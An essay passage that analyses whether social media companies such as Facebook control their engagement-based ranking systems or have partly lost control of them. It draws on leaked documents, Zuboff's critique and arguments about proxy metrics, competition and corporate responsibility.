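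A stand-in measure can also become less accurate as publishers adapt to it, even if the owner keeps ranking posts by the same score. Suppose a post's engagement score is the sum of its value to the reader and its power to provoke, which are independent and each follow a bell curve. If both vary equally from post to post, a post that scores 10 points above the mean gets, on average, 5 of those points from its value. If publishers then learn to provoke, and the variance of provocation rises to four times that of value, only 2 of the 10 points come from value on average, since 10 × 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 2.

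Applying this argument to a real company requires knowing what the owner wanted. Zuckerberg's public reasons for the 2018 change differed from those in staff memos. If he mostly wanted more activity, MSI worked fairly well for him. The loss of users in India is a better example of a proxy metric that failed, because no owner of a social network wants fewer people to use it.

Competition may also deter an owner who sees the problem from correcting it, because a rival that leaves it alone will grow faster. Christiano thinks that states that slowed down would fall behind those that didn't. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to take part. They fear that AI will weaken this dependence, and that competition will push companies to hand more and more decisions to AI.

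Social networks still depend on people to write posts and look at them. Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 partly because it feared users would leave. But people can keep using a feed they dislike if their friends are there, so this dependence protects users less than it might seem to.

The competition argument also holds only if a correction reduces use in the long run and the lost users move to a rival that hasn't made the same correction. These conditions aren't always met. Facebook's test without its quality terms suggests that some corrections eventually increase use. The argument is more convincing for the rivalry between Instagram and TikTok over short videos, but an executive who gives up a useful safeguard for fear of TikTok has misjudged both his own interest and the public's.

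This argument is also in tension with the critics' accounts of market power. Zuboff calls the technology giants an oligopoly, and Doctorow calls them monopolists. The more accurate those descriptions are, the more easily a company could give up some engagement, and the less competition explains why it doesn't. Where competition is the obstacle, rules that bind every platform would help more than appeals to one chief executive.

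### Three inferences from the documents

Much of the public argument over the leaked records depends on three inferences. Each starts from something a document can establish, but its conclusion needs a further premise.

| Inference | What a document shows | Conclusion | Missing premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| From profit to control | The company earned money from posts that did harm | It steered the ranking towards the harm | It knew of the effect and had a workable alternative |
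| From surprise to loss of control | Staff did not expect an effect | The company can't control its ranking | Staff could not reasonably have found out earlier and could not correct the effect later |
| From refusal to ability | An executive turned down a remedy | The company could have prevented the harm | The remedy would have worked on the whole platform |

Profit alone is poor evidence that a company steered its ranking system. Facebook reportedly earned more for a while from users whose ranking it had all but turned off, but nobody concludes that it wanted an unranked feed. A better argument for owner control is that companies keep whatever makes money. If a team launches only the changes that raise engagement in tests, it will gradually build a feed that provokes people, even if no one on the team plans to. The owner exercises control by setting the condition for a launch. This explains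 how a harmful feature can arise unplanned and survive for years. Under this argument, it also matters a great deal when the company learned of the harm, because from then on it is choosing to keep the feature.

Surprise is common in any large software company and is often weak evidence about whether the company controls its systems. Facebook's loss of users in India surprised its staff, but they soon found a remedy. The ranking bug that spread misinformation is stronger evidence of a partial loss of control, because engineers wanted to stop it and couldn't work out how. It also matters whether the surprised employee had worked on the change. And if executives declined to study a feature, they are partly responsible for being surprised by it later.

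A refusal proves that someone had the authority to reject a remedy, but not that the remedy would have worked. Zuboff cites a French study of Facebook's promise to reduce the reach of groups that repeatedly shared misinformation. Engagement with specific posts fell, but the groups' total engagement did not decrease over time, so the remedy Facebook applied seems to have failed. In Stepanov's case the evidence for the remedy is better, but only for some kinds of post. Zuckerberg can still be responsible for refusing to find out whether the wider fix would work, even if it would have fallen short.

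Zuboff sometimes makes the opposite mistake. She lists promises that Facebook broke, including ones about hate speech in Kenya and election misinformation in Brazil, and says the company broke them because it "simply cannot comply". But a company can also break promises because it puts in too little effort. To distinguish inability from lack of effort, one would need to know how many people worked on each problem, what they tried, and whether managers had stopped them from trying anything stronger.

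### Inability as an excuse and profit without direction

Critics of the loss-of-control reading worry that it excuses companies. If Facebook can't foresee what its ranking will do, its executives may seem blameless for the results. Zuboff's best answer is that particular people founded surveillance capitalism for their own purposes, and "What is done by people can be undone by people." An executive who can't predict how a new formula will affect an election can still test it in one country first, or decide not to launch it. Running a system that one can't control is also a decision, and a worse one if the system reaches billions of people.

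This is a strong argument about responsibility, but it doesn't settle how much control firms have over their ranking systems. The owner of a chemical plant may be fully liable for a leak that his engineers can't stop. The people sent to stop it still need to know that the valves don't work, and punishing the owner won't repair the valves. Admitting that a company has lost some control should therefore not reduce its liability, and courts can treat ignorance as negligence.

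Defenders of the loss-of-control reading argue that benefiting from a system is different from directing it, and that the difference matters for choosing a remedy. If executives direct a system in harmful ways because it is profitable, a large enough fine could make them stop. If they merely profit from effects they don't foresee, a fine gives them a reason to look harder, but even a well-meaning owner will need better tests and controls that work. Replacing Zuckerberg, for example, might have changed the decision on Stepanov's proposal, but it would not have helped the engineers find the ranking bug.

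Zuboff's own remedy, ending large-scale data extraction, would make targeted advertising much harder and remove a good part of the money behind the present system. But it has a similar difficulty, because a platform could still reward the party that attacks its opponents. The platform could count the comments on a post without knowing anything else about who wrote them, show everyone the posts with the most comments, and sell ordinary advertisements beside them.
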